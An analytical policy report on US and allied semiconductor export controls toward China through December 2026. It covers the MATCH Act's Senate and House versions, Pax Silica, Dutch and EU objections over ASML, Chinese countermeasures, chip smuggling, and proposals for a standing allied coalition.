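The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The administration then negotiated large chip sales with individual governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

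US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 officials began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip there. In August they agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a 25 per cent charge. On the same day the Justice Department announced a crackdown on smugglers who had been sending H200s to China, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*.

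Under a rule of January 2026, US officials consider applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips score below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the B200. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and a supplier may not send China more than half as much computing power as it sells to American customers. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

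None of the older clubs had charged a fee for a licence. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them. That is a coherent reason to sell chips while withholding the machines that make them, but a fee does not make a dangerous sale safer. The fee also weakens Washington's position when it asks the Dutch to give up sales for the sake of security.

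The policy was still in force in early December 2026 but was producing little trade. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of states cooperating on AI supply chains. The signatories set out shared aims for minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models in a short declaration. They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, respond to subsidised overproduction, and protect sensitive technology. The declaration contains no control list, no rule on refusals and no voting procedure.

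Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the early members, and India, Finland and Sweden joined later. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced their participation at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the initiative, said that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would bring the total to 24 countries, and that the European Union had also joined. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, takes these figures from European press reports. Chile, Costa Rica and Panama belong to none of the four regimes, so Washington did not require members to have a record in export control.

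The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, so it does not require members to control any exports. A government that signs it promises less than one that endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative, because endorsing states at least commit to particular actions.

Joining Pax Silica did not settle the Netherlands' dispute with the United States over export controls. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, signed on 23 June during a visit in which he also lobbied against a bill to restrict ASML's sales. Phoenix TV (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that the two governments agreed about ASML's most advanced machines but not about selling and servicing equipment for older kinds of chip. France was more hostile to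 Pax Silica, which it called an attempt to "colonize Europe".

### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

The bill that Sjoerdsma opposed would set a deadline for the matching controls that the United States had requested. Its sponsors introduced two versions in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026).

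| | Senate version as introduced | House version as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Items** | Everything that already needs a licence for China; all immersion lithography machines; certain etching and deposition tools; one further category unless officials exempt an item | The same, but with three further categories |
| **Barred factories** | Chinese-owned advanced chip factories; every plant of SMIC, Huawei and three other chip companies; every plant of a Chinese equipment maker | Similar, but also plants that these companies once owned |
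| **Test after 150 days** | For each ally, officials certify that it has matching controls, or that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | Officials certify that all allies have matching controls, or list those that do not |
| **Unilateral extension** | Follows a certificate that diplomacy has failed | Follows unless officials certify that all allies comply; applies mainly to exports from the listed countries |
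| **Extra time** | One waiver of up to 90 days | One waiver of up to 90 days |
| **Expiry** | None | After five years |

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and factories it covers. The list would include any tool that China and the other target countries cannot make well enough or in large enough quantities. The Senate defines a large enough quantity as 75 per cent of those countries' own demand. The test applies as of the date of enactment, so a tool that Chinese firms learn to make in bulk after that date would still count.

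Meanwhile, American diplomats would ask each ally to refuse licences for the listed machines anywhere in China, and to refuse the barred factories all relevant goods and servicing. The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of South Korean chipmakers.

The officials would judge each ally's controls after 150 days. In 2023, Japan took 177 days to go from its understanding with Washington to working controls, and the Netherlands took 217. At that pace, both would miss the 150-day deadline but finish within the 240 days that a waiver allows. To grant the waiver, officials would have to certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

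An ally could meet the bill's requirements without naming China in its law, because the bill accepts other policies with "the same practical effect". The Dutch could keep a control list that names no country and refuse every application to export to China, as they did with EUV machines. They would find it harder to match the ban on supplying particular factories, because European export law gives governments little power to blacklist a company over ordinary chipmaking.

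Under the bill, the Commerce Department would claim direct authority over the exports of any ally that failed to adopt its own controls. The bill would cover any foreign machine with American content, or with a chip presumably made using American technology. This would override the exemption that Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries received in December 2024. American officials could lift the controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its controls.

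The two versions differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. In the Senate version, the extension applies only to an ally that officials have certified as failing, so a reluctant administration could break the law by missing the deadline without affecting ASML's exports. The House version makes the extension the default, although officials could still limit where it applies by leaving a country off their list.

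The Senate test also has a drafting problem. Diplomats would ask allies to control only "covered" equipment, but an ally qualifies for the certificate only if it controls "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment". A government could therefore do everything Washington requested and still not qualify.

### The bill's position in early December 2026

Supporters attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House version with one that the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

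On 3 December Scott signalled support for adding the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed. The negotiators expected to release the combined text within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

The negotiators had changed the bill since April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Under the amended bill, ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original bill required officials to refuse it.

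Two companion measures cover finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for exported AI chips. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, the Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

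### The sponsors' case and the allies' objections

The sponsors argue that American controls fail when foreign toolmakers can sell what American firms cannot. The Office of Senator Kim presented the bill as a way to close those gaps, and the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) stressed that the tools support China's military modernisation. Supporters quoted in the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* also want the United States and its allies to gain the next decade's chipmaking growth and jobs. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former White House official, also said that export controls protect economic as well as security advantages.

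The Dutch government objects mainly to losing control over its own licences. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said that if it passed, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it. That request would be more likely to succeed under the Senate's certificate than under the House's default.

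Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He added that European controls worked and that there was no leakage. That does not address the complaint of the bill's sponsors, which is about legal sales. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, they want to close the gaps that let China buy advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States.

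The companies would bear much of the cost. If ASML's total sales in 2026 are similar to those of 2025, the share it expects from China would be worth more than €6 billion. Its supplier Zeiss warned of a disproportionate burden on European firms and disruption to supply chains.

Earlier attempts to coerce allies had mixed results. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington lifted the sanctions within five months. ASML would find it harder to defy Washington, because it builds essential light sources in San Diego and American officials could stop their export. Over time, this threat gives European and Japanese firms a reason to replace American parts.

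### China's countermeasures

China had imposed controls on raw materials before the MATCH Act appeared. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking tools. In October it announced a rule that, like the American rules it had criticised, claimed authority over other countries' exports. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the products' value. China suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States.

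The Dutch government had already taken a narrower measure in September 2025, when it issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers could not easily replace them, and some cut production. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

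China also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20 in July 2025, and officials later pressed Chinese firms to buy domestic chips. When members of Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

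### What the chip controls have achieved

Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but nobody knows how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to work from press reports, prices and court cases.

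Nvidia offers software called Fleet Intelligence that can help locate its chips. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The requirement should make it harder to move servers out of a known data centre unnoticed, but it will not stop Chinese customers from renting servers that stay there.

Despite the smuggling, China remains short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

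A comparison of two sites cannot measure the gap between two countries, and this one leaves out the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It does suggest that the equipment controls matter, since Huawei depends on factories that cannot buy EUV machines. Chinese officials also caused part of the shortage by discouraging purchases that Washington had begun to allow.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. This does not show that Huawei's chips can also replace Nvidia's for training new models, which is more demanding than answering users' questions. But a company that can serve its customers on domestic chips can save its scarcer foreign ones for training, which makes the export controls less effective.

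### Proposals for a standing allied coalition

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies without giving them a vote. Several analysts have instead proposed a lasting group. In 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine suggested a "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. In 2022 Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed selecting allies based on the technology they produce.

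The nuclear suppliers' history supports Wolf and Weinstein's argument. The Zangger Committee's rules were vulnerable because France stayed outside. The T-12 would have left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, and nobody can make the best AI chips without them. Pax Silica, by contrast, includes 24 countries, many of which make no relevant equipment, so it would be a poor place to agree on how precise a lithography machine must be before export controls apply.

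A coalition would also need a voting rule. The Dutch would probably insist on consensus, as France did in 1975, since a majority could vote to block ASML's sales. Consensus is safer among a few allies than in a body that includes Russia, and the founders could still add the suspension clause that the Wassenaar Arrangement lacks. A CoCom-style veto over individual sales would give the United States most of what the MATCH Act is meant to achieve, but it would also let the Dutch veto American sales of H200s, which Washington is unlikely to accept.

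Sharing the costs of export controls may matter more than voting. In 2022 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, and Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, proposed an "economic Article 5", under which democracies would respond together when an authoritarian state used trade to punish one of them. Such an agreement would have helped the Netherlands during the Nexperia dispute, but it would not replace sales that an ally gave up under its own export controls. Nobody has offered ASML or the Dutch government anything like the American aid that supported CoCom in its early years. The Senate version of the MATCH Act recommends "positive incentives" but provides no money for them.

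Other proposals focus on non-members. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI governance, proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. The bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's and could produce the same quarrel over how much suppliers owe other countries. A coalition could avoid this by promising a fixed amount of computing power on published conditions. The American quotas of January 2025 were this specific, but Washington set them alone and withdrew them within four months.

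Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify whether each country regulates civilian AI adequately. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries without a certificate. With an outside certifier, a refused buyer could find out which standard its government had failed to meet, which would answer a complaint that the older regimes never resolved. Certification would not reveal every violation, as Iraq showed when it passed nuclear inspections before 1991.

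Trager and colleagues used the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, as one of their models. A formal link to the UN would make a coalition more acceptable to many of the states that supported China's resolution in December 2026, but it would also make it harder to include Taiwan. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan has no seat at the UN or in its aviation agency, and China opposes giving it one. Taiwan does not belong to any of the four regimes either. Pax Silica avoided the membership problem by letting Taiwan endorse the initiative without signing.
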